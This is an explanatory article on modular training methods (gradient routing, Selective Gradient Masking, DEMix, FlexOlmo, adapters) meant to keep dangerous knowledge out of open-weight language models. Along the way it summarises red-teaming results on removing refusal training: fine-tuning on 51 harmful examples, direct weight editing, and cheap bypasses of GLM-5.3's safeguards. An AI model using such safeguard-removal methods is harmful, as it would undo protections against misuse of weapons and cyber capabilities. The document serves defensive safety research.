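# Modular training as a safeguard for open-weight AI models

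## Open weights, fine-tuning and the idea of leaving a module out

Modular training is a family of methods that concentrate an AI model's knowledge of one field, such as virology, in a designated part of the network. The developer can then delete or lock that part before publishing the model, and keep the complete version for users it trusts. The methods date from 2024 to 2026. Their most discussed use is in open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Z.ai's GLM, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

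*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several advantages of open-weight models: people can host them privately, adapt them to their own tasks and rely on them without fear that the provider will change or withdraw them. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. But once the weights are public, attackers can easily remove the usual safeguard, which is training the model to refuse dangerous requests. An attacker who removed the refusals would gain much less if the published model lacked the dangerous knowledge.

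### How a language model learns, and where

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every possible next token. Before training, the weights are random, so the predictions are useless.

In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a large body of text, often trillions of tokens, and scores each prediction with a loss. The loss is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The average loss over many documents on one subject roughly measures the model's knowledge of that subject, since a model with knowledge of virology predicts virology papers better than one without it. Work on modular training tracks two such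 averages. Forget loss is the loss on the target domain, the field the developer wants to keep out of the public model, and should be high. Retain loss is the loss on everything else and should stay low.

Training lowers the loss by means of gradients. The gradient for a weight is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and each training step moves every weight a little way downhill:

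new weight = old weight − η × gradient

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that the developer chooses. Nothing in this rule assigns a subject to a place. A virology paper produces gradients for weights all over the network, a recipe does the same, and after enough steps the traces of both lie on top of each other. Most modular methods intervene at this step, by changing which weights a given document may move.

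Nearly all current language models are transformers, and two of their components, attention heads and MLP layers, come up often in this field. Each token has a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Attention heads carry information between tokens. A head computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, then adds information from those tokens, weighted by relevance, to the current token's vector. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each token's vector x separately. In its simplest form it computes W₂ · f(W₁ · x), where the matrix W₁ expands the vector into a longer list of intermediate values called neurons, f is a simple nonlinear function such as setting negative values to zero, and W₂ maps the result back to the original size.

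Attention heads and neurons each add their output to a running total, so one can remove a head or a block of neurons and the network will still run, though perhaps badly. A module here is a designated set of parameters meant to hold one domain's knowledge and to be removable. The core is the set of parameters that serve general tasks and stay in every version of the model. Ablation means deleting the module or setting its parameters to zero.

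Fine-tuning continues a model's training by the same rule, on a smaller and more deliberately chosen dataset. Developers use it to turn a predictor of web text into an assistant, and to teach the assistant to refuse. But anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model too. A variant called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, so people can fine-tune large models on modest hardware. Adversarial fine-tuning means retraining released weights to recover a capability that the developer removed. A model's tamper resistance is the amount of data and compute needed to do this.

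### What a developer gives up on release

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, sort the safeguards on AI models into four kinds. Developers can limit what a model is able to do, train it to behave well, control it from outside with monitors and content filters, or restrict who gets access. They point out that outside control and restricted access both disappear when a model's weights are open.

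Every request to a closed model passes through the provider's own machines, so the provider can run a classifier (a smaller model that flags dangerous requests or answers), ban an account, or fix a vulnerability after someone finds it. Anthropic, for instance, invites security researchers to submit ways around the cyber safeguards on its Fable 5 model for review. When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, their requests never reach the developer. The developer may publish a classifier alongside the weights, but a user with bad intentions will leave it switched off. The developer also can't recall the weights, because copies sit on private disks and people pass them on. AISI describes the resulting risk of misuse, for models with dangerous capabilities, as "persistent and irreversible".

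That leaves training for good behaviour and limits on capability, and developers of open-weight models have mostly relied on refusal training. Refusal training changes how a model responds to certain kinds of request, but doesn't require it to forget anything. A model can score perfectly on refusal while still predicting the text of virology papers as well as before. If the knowledge is still there, an attacker only has to undo the change in behaviour, which is much easier than teaching the model the subject.

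### The safety gap

How much difference this makes is something one can measure. Dombrowski and colleagues define the safety gap as the difference in effective dangerous capabilities between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards. Since no public benchmark pairs truly dangerous questions with expert answers (and publishing one would itself be a hazard), they estimate the quantity as a product:

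effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless but serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The researchers read the model's choice from the probabilities it assigns to the letters A to D, so that a refusal can't hide hazardous knowledge. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers, as judged by another language model. For biology, they used 283 such requests.

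They then stripped the safeguards from Llama-3 models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. One technique was fine-tuning on just 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Another was editing the weights directly, which needs no training, but they lacked the hardware to do this on the largest model. They also fine-tuned on small sets of harmless examples, because earlier work had found that even well-meant fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

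The released models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, while the models stripped of their safeguards complied with up to 95%. Accuracy on the biology questions ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. When accuracy is multiplied by compliance, a model with 85% accuracy scores 0.04 at 5% compliance and 0.81 at 95%.

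The gap widens as models grow because accuracy rises with size. Most of the released models stayed below 0.05 at every size (the exception was a 70-billion-parameter version that complied more readily from the start), so a developer who tests only the safeguarded version sees little change with size and may be falsely reassured. The fine-tuning attack lowered the quality of answers to ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller drops in larger models, while the direct edit did almost no damage.

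The product is a crude measure, as the researchers acknowledge. A model may handle harmless questions better than dangerous ones, in which case the score overstates the danger. With four options, blind guessing gets 25% right, so a fully compliant model that knew nothing would still score 0.25, which matters for any attempt to remove knowledge. The study also covers only two model families, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, with fairly ordinary safeguards. These limitations don't affect the flat accuracy figures, which matter most here because they show that refusal training changed what the models would answer but barely changed what they knew.

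### GLM-5.3

A case from 2026 shows the same thing in a far more capable model. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, launched GLM-5.3 that August, at first only for selected security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation. Baptista and Chen reported that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the screening and monitoring, so only the refusal training necessarily comes with the weights.

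In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis that Anthropic published on 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks did not succeed against Anthropic's own safeguarded Claude models. According to *Open weights, no brakes*, a commentary on that analysis (Vonk, 2026), Anthropic's team spent about 2,200 GPU hours, or roughly $4,400, on removing the refusals, and estimated that people who had done it before would need about $1,200. The share of clearly harmful requests that the model refused fell from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, with no loss of performance on science questions. Modified versions were online within days of the model's release.

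The capability behind those refusals was considerable. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete working exploit for a known browser-engine bug in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release, did so in 56 of 410.

Anthropic sells closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, so Vonk is right to point out that the finding serves Anthropic's commercial interests. But others found much the same. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model up to that point, though it placed the model about four months behind the best American ones. AISI tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. It met few refusals and got past them by trying again.

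It is much less clear whether serious harm has followed. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights were released, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. A month is a short time, and the developer has no logs from copies run on private machines, so I would not expect public attribution to come quickly. But the evidence so far concerns how easily the safeguards can be removed, and serious harm remains a prediction.

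### Taking the knowledge out

If behaviour training fails against anyone with the weights, the remaining option is to limit capability.

Data filtering removes target-domain text before pretraining, so the model never learns from it. This leaves no hidden knowledge for an attacker to uncover, except whatever the filter missed, and experiments have since measured how much retraining such a model withstands. The drawback is that the omission is permanent for everybody. A vaccine laboratory that needs the virology gets the same model as the public, with the virology missing, unless the developer pays for a second pretraining run on the full data. The developer must also decide what to leave out before pretraining, the most expensive step, without yet knowing what the finished model will be able to do.

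Post-hoc unlearning trains a finished model further to erase the knowledge. A simple version raises the loss on target-domain text while keeping it low on everything else. This takes little compute compared with pretraining, and the developer can keep the original as the full version. But as with refusal training, the model may stop producing the knowledge without losing it. Dombrowski and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning restored supposedly unlearned capabilities, and other work in which researchers extracted the information by altering the model's internal state as it ran.

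Modular training aims to remove dangerous knowledge as thoroughly as filtering the training data does, while still giving the developer versions of the model with and without that knowledge, as unlearning does. The developer trains the model on the dangerous text in a way that puts the resulting knowledge in a separate module, then releases the model without that module. One method, GRAM, uses several modules that the developer can keep or delete separately.

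### The argument in six premises

The case for releasing models in this way is a chain of claims, each of which could fail without the others.

1. **The danger rests on knowledge that can be labelled in training data.** Someone, or some classifier, must be able to pick out the documents that teach the dangerous subject. This is plausible for a field with its own literature, such as virology. It is less obviously true of hacking. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's ability to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. A developer could label those exercises, but the skill also draws on ordinary programming, which no one wants to remove.

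2. **Training can confine that knowledge to a module.** Ordinary gradients reach every weight, so the method must override them. It must also cope with mistakes in the labels, since in a collection of trillions of tokens some target-domain text will pass as harmless.

3. **Deleting the module leaves little behind.** Target-domain knowledge that ends up in the core despite the developer's efforts is called leakage. The natural comparison is with a filtered model: after ablation, the forget loss should be about as high as if the model had never seen the data.

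4. **Restoring the knowledge costs an attacker much.** A high forget loss doesn't establish this, because a model can predict a subject badly and still relearn it suspiciously fast. "Much" also needs a scale. At the bottom are the 51 examples and the few thousand dollars that sufficed against refusal training. At the top is the cost of teaching the subject to a model that never met it, which an attacker can always attempt with any open model. Deletion alone can't be expected to do better than that.

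5. **The remaining model is still worth releasing.** Dangerous and useful knowledge may overlap so far that removing one harms the other, a problem known as entanglement. Z.ai defended its release on the ground that small security teams and open-source developers need advanced tools for cyber-defence. A version without the cyber knowledge would be of little use to them.

6. **The method beats simpler ones at acceptable cost.** Data filtering is the rival to beat. Modular training has to come close to its protection while costing less than a second pretraining run, and the saving counts only if the developer wants a full version in the first place. Developers also disagree about whether the most capable models should have open weights at all.

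If premises 1 to 4 hold for some domain, a developer can publish a model that lacks the dangerous capability and in which that capability is hard to restore. Whether anyone would have reason to do so depends on premises 5 and 6. Premise 4 is especially important. Post-hoc unlearning already lets developers offer a public model that does badly on the target domain and a full version for trusted users, but it has trouble meeting premise 4 because fine-tuning can bring the capability back. A modular method that has passed only an ablation test may have the same problem.

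## What makes part of a model separable

Deleting a module can remove a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject and still leave a model worth publishing, depending on where training stored what the model learned. Three conditions must hold for this to work.

Containment means that the module holds the target domain's knowledge and the rest of the network does not. Comparison with a filtered model tests this. Dispensability means that the core works as well without the module as with it, so deleting the module barely changes the retain loss. Composability means that modules work in any combination, each adding its own domain without disturbing the others. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), which introduced GRAM, calls the set of domains left switched on in one version of a model its capability profile. Four modules allow 16 profiles, so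 testing each module alone leaves most profiles untested.

Composability matters when different trusted users need access to different subjects. A developer who only wants to keep one subject from the public does not need it.

### How a useful module can contain very little

An invented example shows why containment is easy to misjudge. Suppose a network has to pick between two next words in virology sentences, one right and one wrong. The core adds c to the score of the right word and the module adds m, and the probability of the right word is

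p = 1 / (1 + e^−(c + m))

Both contributions start at zero, so p is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The network is then trained on virology text in the ordinary way. Because the score is the sum of c and m, they have the same gradient and grow at the same rate. If training stops when each reaches 2, the score is 4, p is 0.98 and the loss is 0.02.

Deleting the module lowers the total to 2, which gives a p of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. The core also learned virology, so the deletion moves the loss only 16% of the way from 0.02 to 0.69, the loss of a network with no virology training. Judging the module by the sevenfold rise in loss would overstate its importance.

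If training had updated only the module, c would be 0 and m would be 4. The complete network would behave identically, so no test on it could distinguish the two cases, but deleting the module would return the loss to 0.69. Finding that a module is active on virology text, or that performance on virology drops without it, doesn't help much either, because both also happen when training has updated the rest of the network. The informative test is to compare the network without its module to a model that was never trained on the data.

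### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models already come in parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer gives way to a set of smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router. The router multiplies a token's vector x by a small matrix to get one score per expert, and the k experts with the highest scores run. The layer's output is their weighted sum,

y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ is an expert and gᵢ its weight, computed from the scores. The purpose is to save computation. Such models can use as little as 2 to 15% of their parameters on any one input, according to Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*. Router and experts learn together by ordinary gradients, usually with an added penalty, the load-balancing loss, that pushes the router to use all experts about equally.

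Researchers have looked for experts that specialize in a whole field, such as medicine or law, and have mostly not found them. If experts were divided this way, a developer could delete the one for virology. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) used a language model to label hundreds of experts from the text on which they were most active. The labels described small tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX (a typesetting language), and seldom a whole field like biology.

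Lasy and colleagues found that experts are only partly specialized by subject. For each expert, they took the 20 internal features that best predicted when the router would select it, then grouped the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 features in one cluster. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, each expert's features were spread across 11.3 clusters on average, compared with 16.6 for a random assignment. They suggest that load balancing is partly responsible, because when a training batch contains only a few subjects, spreading its tokens evenly across experts means sending each subject to many of them.

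Yet individual neurons inside the experts do specialize somewhat by subject. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked the neurons inside the experts of six models by how much they contributed to text from fields such as medicine, mathematics and code, and kept the top 6.25% for each field. Two samples of text from the same field shared 58 to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different fields shared 15 to 24%. Between 13 and 23% of the experts held 66 to 83% of the neurons selected for only one field.

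That is still a poor basis for deletion. Removing every expert rich in medical neurons would leave in place between a sixth and a third of the exclusively medical neurons, and all the neurons that medicine shares with other fields. It would also remove experts that other subjects use. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) move hazardous knowledge into newly added experts, and warn that zeroing the original experts on which hazardous text most depends would severely damage general ability. So an ordinary mixture-of-experts model fails on both containment and dispensability. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) explains that, in general, there is no reason to expect routing to follow human categories without an explicit training objective.

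### Training a mixture for modularity

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) supplied such an objective, designed to let people with limited memory load only the experts they need. During training, the router's scores are averaged over a whole document, the experts with the highest averages form a pool, and every token in the document must use experts from that pool. This requires no subject labels, because a document usually stays on one subject. The pool size varies randomly between documents so that the finished model works with subsets of different sizes. Balancing the load over a few documents at a time conflicted with the shared pool, because it pushed tokens from the same document toward different experts. Balancing over many documents at once removed most of the conflict.

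The team trained EMO, a mixture-of-experts model with 14 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active per token, on a trillion tokens. For comparison, they also trained a conventional mixture-of-experts model of the same size. With all 128 experts, the two scored about the same on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge (42.8% against 42.4%). The team then kept only the experts most relevant to one field, such as physics or history, and tested each model on that field. Keeping a quarter of the experts lowered EMO's score by about 1 percentage point and the conventional model's by about 10. Keeping an eighth lowered them by 3 and about 15 points. The tokens that EMO routed alike came from recognisable topics, such as health or US politics, while those that the conventional model routed alike were things like prepositions and definite articles.

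This is good evidence that one field can do without most of the network. To withhold virology, however, removing the virology experts must disable virology while leaving every other field intact. Wang and colleagues mention switching off risky biomedical knowledge as a possible future use, but they measured what the experts they kept could still do, not what those experts could no longer do. There are reasons to expect virology knowledge to leak into the rest of the model. The attention layers and one always-active expert learn from every document, and the average document can draw on about half of the 127 routed experts, since pool sizes range from 8 to 127.

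### One expert per domain

An older design assigns the experts by hand. *DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) gave each of eight sources of text, among them medical papers, court opinions and Reddit comments, its own expert in every layer. The goal was a model that could learn new domains without forgetting old ones and could drop unwanted ones, such as hate speech. During training, only the expert for a document's source runs, so a medical paper never updates the legal expert. Each domain has its own MLPs, but all eight share attention and the token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input). When the source of a text is unknown, the model weights the experts by how well each has predicted the text so far.

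The removal experiment by Gururangan and colleagues includes the comparison needed in the invented example. They tested a small model with a domain's expert active and again with that expert disabled, then trained another model with the domain's data replaced by old books. They report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so higher means worse prediction. The last column below converts the figures back to loss and shows how far disabling the expert moved the model toward the one never trained on the domain, as a share of the full distance.

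| Domain | Expert active | Expert removed | Never trained on domain | Share of distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 | 71% |
| Computer science papers | 15.7 | 22.4 | 25.4 | 74% |
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 91% |
| News articles | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 | over 100% |
| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 | about 86% |

The model stored most of what it learned about a domain in that domain's expert. For medicine, though, more than a quarter of the benefit of training on the data remained after the expert was deleted, most likely in the shared attention and embeddings. The researchers say that removing an expert does not guarantee forgetting. Containment is therefore partial, and it is weakest in the two scientific domains, which are the closest in the study to virology.

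DEMix does better on the other conditions. Running each domain on its own expert alone gave an average perplexity only about 3% higher than mixing all eight experts. Adding eight experts for new domains cut perplexity on those domains from 21.4 to 16.0 and very slightly improved it on the original ones. But each expert has to learn separately whatever the domains have in common. In the largest model, Reddit text had a perplexity of 30.6 with its own expert, compared with 28.4 in a conventional model that shared everything across domains. GRAM later used domain-specific modules too, but put a large shared MLP beside them.

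### Adapters on a frozen model

LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a few added ones, offers stricter separation. The added weights form two thin matrices, A and B, whose product joins the original matrix W, so that the layer computes

(W + B·A) · x

If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the inner dimension of B·A (its rank) is 64, then A and B together have about 3% as many numbers as W. Removing B·A restores the original model bit for bit. Training the adapter never changed the core, so no information from the adapter's training data can have entered it.

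*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) builds an access-control system on this. It is meant for organisations such as hospitals, where a cardiologist may see patient notes but the finance office may not, and where the law may require a record to be deleted. Each group of documents gets its own adapter. For every query, a retrieval model ranks the adapters by relevance, and the system excludes those the user isn't allowed to access. If a document is withdrawn, only the adapter trained on it needs retraining.

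One study tested four open models of about 7 billion parameters, with one adapter for each of 21 websites. Each model had to complete the second half of a document from the first. The Mistral model's perplexity was 1.9 with every adapter available and 28.2 without the adapter for the document's website. Deleting particular documents and retraining their adapter raised perplexity on those documents from 1.4 to 15.4.

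These effects are large, but they concern memorised documents rather than knowledge of a subject. Each adapter was trained on its documents ten times, and the test measured recall of those same documents. Removing an adapter that taught a model virology would still leave whatever the base model had learned about virology from the web, which could be a lot. To make that knowledge removable, a developer would need a base model pretrained without virology and an adapter big enough to hold the whole field. Roland and colleagues doubt that LoRA has the capacity to learn capabilities at the scale of pretraining.

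The adapters also combined badly. Fleshman and colleagues tried averaging the two or three most relevant ones:

| Model | Right adapter excluded | Best adapter alone | Best two averaged | Best three averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 16.1 | 4.2 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma | 68.0 | 3.1 | 588 | 1,456 |
| Llama-2 | 15.2 | 2.4 | 19.5 | 25.8 |
| Mistral | 28.2 | 1.9 | 34.8 | 43.0 |

The retrieval model ranked the right adapter among its top three at least 93% of the time, so retrieval didn't cause the problem. The researchers call the results reasonable for every model except Gemma. That seems generous, because in three of the four models, averaging the top two adapters gave a worse perplexity than excluding the right adapter altogether. Each adapter was trained as the only addition to the base model, so nothing in its training prepared it to be combined with others.

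### Experts trained apart and joined later

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia et al., 2025) is designed for data owners who want to contribute to a shared model without handing over their data, and who may later want to withdraw. Each owner starts from the same public model and copies its MLPs to make a second expert. The owner then freezes the original expert and the attention layers, and trains only the copy and its row of the router on private data. Because every copy learns to work alongside the same public expert, the copies work together fairly well when combined into one mixture, even though they were never trained together.

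The public model had 7 billion parameters and had been trained on a trillion tokens. Shi and colleagues added seven experts, for fields such as mathematics, code and news, each trained on 50 billion tokens. The average score over 31 tasks rose from 42.4 to 52.4. In a smaller version with four experts, most of the gain depended on the frozen partner. The average was 46.7 with it and 38.8 without it, compared with 36.9 for the public model. FlexOlmo therefore does much better on composability than averaged adapters, though the researchers tested only a few of the possible combinations. The experts are large, bringing the complete model to 37 billion parameters. *FlexMoRE* (2026) replaces some of them with low-rank adapters attached to the public expert.

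When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert from FlexOlmo, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same on unrelated tasks. They also say that removing an expert guarantees complete removal of its owner's data, which is right, because no other parameters were trained on that data. But the guarantee covers only the documents, and the model may have learned the same skill from other data. A classifier had removed news articles from the public model's training data, yet that model still scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the complete model, so general web text had taught most of the skill. In mathematics the public model scored only 8.2 and the complete model 48.5, so the private data must have taught far more of that skill. How well FlexOlmo confines a subject to one expert therefore depends on how much the public data has already taught.

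Freezing the core also has drawbacks. A conventional mixture trained on all the data at once averaged 51.5 in the four-expert comparison, against FlexOlmo's 47.8, though it used about twice the computation. Freezing also works less well for later stages of training. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to instruction-following and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The experts did markedly worse with the shared layers frozen, so the team unfroze all of these layers for reinforcement learning and then averaged the different versions of them.

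The resulting experts combine well. Adding experts for tool use and safety left the mathematics and code scores within about 2 points of their earlier levels, although the general chat score ended up about 10 points below the original model's. But each expert's skills are less well contained, because the averaged attention layers have learned from every expert's practice and would remain if someone deleted one of the experts. Morrison and colleagues didn't test deletion, which was not their purpose. Containment matters for hacking because GLM-5.3 acquired that skill partly through this sort of practice.

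For a subject that consists mainly of written knowledge, such as virology, a developer could still follow FlexOlmo's recipe by filtering virology out of the public data, training the core on what remains, and adding a virology expert for trusted users. Deleting that expert would leave a model trained on filtered data, which could still contain any virology the filter had missed. Gradient routing is designed to avoid both the frozen core and this dependence on perfect labels. It trains the core and the module together and controls which of them each document can update.

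## Training marked parameters on marked data

Gradient routing, introduced in *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), uses the whole network to predict each document, but a mask based on the document's label determines which weights the gradients reach.

Their masks act on activations, the intermediate values that one layer passes to the next. If a is such a value, the next layer receives

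mask · a + (1 − mask) · stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient pass back through it. The sum always equals a, so the prediction stays the same whatever the mask. With a mask of 1 the gradient flows back as usual, and with a mask of 0 it stops there. Values in between weaken it, and negative values make a weight move the wrong way on purpose.

### Expand, route, ablate

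Cloud and colleagues removed knowledge from a model using a method they call Expand, Route, Ablate. They added new neurons to some of the model's layers, trained it from scratch while routing the target text to those neurons, and then deleted them. A few steps of ordinary training on general text repaired some of the damage.

The team tested gradient routing on a small model with 28 million parameters, using TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by a language model. The target domain was any story containing words such as "tree" or "forest", about a fifth of the data. Filtering the data gave the most durable removal when every tree story was labelled, but routing raised the forget loss more than filtering did when some labels were missing. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, a forum essay in favour of the method, puts the increase at about 0.5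 for routing and 0.3 for filtering when half the tree stories had labels. However, the retain loss worsened in proportion to the amount of text the team routed.

A larger test, on a model of 700 million parameters, used very crude labels. The team picked 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", and routed only those tokens to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting the neurons raised the loss by about 1.7 on virology text and by 1.9 on general web text. The rest of the network had come to depend on these neurons, so they were not dispensable. After 32 repair steps on general text and a short retraining on two virology examples, the virology loss was 0.18 above its original level and the general loss 0.03 above. This is a modest amount of forgetting, but 0.17 of the 0.18 remained when the team left the 20 tokens out of the calculation, so routing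 a few words had also moved knowledge about related words into the neurons.

The method needed a lot of adjustment. In the post announcing it, also called *Gradient Routing*, the team reported tuning which tokens to route, how many neurons to assign and what learning rates to use, and warned that this tuning might cost too much on larger models. They thought that if the whole approach failed, the most likely reason would be that it made models too much worse at everything else.

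### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which changes both what the masks act on and how the core trains. SGTM reserves an attention head and some MLP neurons in every layer as the module, without adding anything to the network. For each reserved neuron, the module includes one row of W₁ and one column of W₂ in the formula W₂ · f(W₁ · x). For each reserved head, it includes the matrices that compute the head's relevance scores and the information it passes on, along with the head's slice of the matrix that writes the result back to the token's vector. Everything else belongs to the core, normally including the token embeddings.

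The training data comes in three groups, and each gets its own treatment:

| Label on the text | During prediction | Weights that change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Target domain | The whole network runs | Module only |
| General | The module's weights count as zero | Core only |
| No label | The whole network runs | Core and module |

Text goes into the unlabelled group when the classifier can't classify it confidently. In the experiments, most of the general text also went into this group, because the core needs only a modest amount of training without the module. During that training, the core has to predict text labelled as general without the module, which prevents the dependence that spoiled the virology test. After training, the developer permanently sets the module's weights to zero.

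### Why masking parameter gradients leaks less

SGTM computes all gradients normally and then discards the ones for core weights whenever the text has a target label. This sounds like a technicality, but masking activations leaves a gap that one neuron is enough to show. Suppose the neuron computes a = f(w₁ · x) and adds w₂ · a to the layer's output. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. The chain rule gives

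gradient for w₂ = g · a

gradient for w₁ = g · w₂ · f′(w₁ · x) · x

Suppose the neuron belongs to the core and the text is about virology. A mask on the activation stops the gradient at a before it reaches w₁, so w₁ doesn't change. But w₂ sits between a and the loss, where the mask has no effect, so it still receives the gradient g · a. The core therefore learns some virology through its output weights. The same happens in attention, where each head's result passes through an output matrix. SGTM prevents this by setting the gradients for both weights to zero.

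Masking activations also distorts the gradients that remain. It blocks part of the signal that would otherwise reach earlier layers, where it is needed to train the module's own neurons based on how their output affects the layers above. With SGTM, those neurons receive the complete signal. SGTM also masks every layer, whereas Cloud and colleagues masked only some and let the others be updated by all the data.

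Shilov and colleagues compared these variants on a model trained to forget biology, using the Wikipedia set-up described below. When activation gradients were masked, the finished model's losses roughly matched those of an ordinary model a fifth of the way through training on filtered data. Two looser versions of SGTM, which let biology articles update the output matrices, predicted general text better than full SGTM did, but they forgot less biology than a filtered model with the same retain loss.

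### Removing Spanish

The cleanest test of SGTM used two languages, because the researchers knew the correct label of every document. They had a language model translate the TinyStories collection into Spanish, then trained a 64-million-parameter model on both versions, using 466 million tokens of English and 718 million of Spanish. Spanish was the target domain. In each layer, the module consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons. Since Spanish stories contain many tokens that English ones don't, text in both languages could update the embeddings.

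The team then left a growing share of the Spanish text unlabelled, to imitate a classifier that misses some Spanish. For comparison, they trained a filtered model normally on all the text except the labelled Spanish, so its training data still included the unlabelled Spanish.

Deleting a module can make the probabilities of some tokens far too low, which raises the loss even though a trivial correction would reverse the increase. To avoid counting this increase as forgetting, the researchers trained a single adjustment for each token in the vocabulary before measuring the loss.

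SGTM had a higher forget loss than filtering at every share of hidden Spanish tested. When 1% of the Spanish was hidden, its forget loss was close to that of a model that had seen no Spanish. SGTM did worse on English, where its retain loss was about what the filtered model had reached after 80% of its training. Further tests also varied how often the classifier mislabeled English as Spanish. SGTM's advantage was greatest when the classifier identified between 40% and 80% of the Spanish, and it disappeared when the classifier identified all of it. So the case for SGTM over filtering, at least for producing the public version of a model, depends on the labels being incomplete.

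### Absorption

The unlabelled Spanish stories did surprisingly little harm, given that nothing prevented them from updating the core. Cloud and colleagues propose that this is due to absorption, the tendency of unlabelled text from the target domain to train the module that already specializes in that domain. Training on labelled text builds features in the module that help predict text on that subject. These features are also active on unlabelled text about the same subject, where they improve the prediction. That leaves less error to correct, and so less pressure on the core to learn the subject.

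The invented network from the previous section illustrates the size of the effect. Its core adds c to the score of the right word, and its module adds m. One training step on a virology sentence raises c by η · (1 − p), where p is the probability of the right word. If labelled text has already raised m to 4 while c is still 0, then p is 0.98 and an unlabelled sentence raises c by 0.018η. A filtered model has no module, so if the filter misses the same sentence, p starts at 0.5 and c rises by 0.5η, about 28 times as much. In a real network, the gradient for an output weight is g · a, so training on Spanish text has little effect on the output weights of neurons that are inactive on it. After some training, the neurons most active on Spanish should be the module's.

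This only works if the module runs while the network reads unlabelled text. In DEMix, the design with one expert per domain, it doesn't. When Cloud and colleagues gave DEMix incomplete labels, the unlabelled tree stories went to the general expert, which had to learn about trees from scratch because the tree expert was switched off. Deleting the tree expert then left that knowledge in place. According to the forum essay, the module also needs enough capacity, or whatever doesn't fit will end up in the core. It needs a head start too, because a module that hasn't learned anything yet can't keep the core from learning the same material.

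The earliest evidence came from a 303-million-parameter model in which Cloud and colleagues routed one token, "California", to one position in each token's vector. Afterwards, that position was also associated with Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed.

### Measuring leakage

Some target-domain knowledge reaches the core all the same. Shilov and colleagues express this leakage as a ratio:

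leakage = N(ordinary) / N(unlabelled)

N(unlabelled) is the number of unlabelled target-domain tokens in the SGTM model's training data. To find N(ordinary), the researchers train ordinary models on the same general text plus varying amounts of target-domain text, then identify the amount that gives the same forget loss as the SGTM model has after deletion. The ratio measures how much the core learned from the missed text relative to what an ordinary model would have learned from it. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model trains on missed text in the ordinary way.

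In one run, 20% of the Spanish had no label, which is 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens:

leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

The core thus needed about 149 tokens of unlabelled Spanish to learn what an ordinary model learns from one. For this model size, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when at most 40% of the Spanish was hidden.

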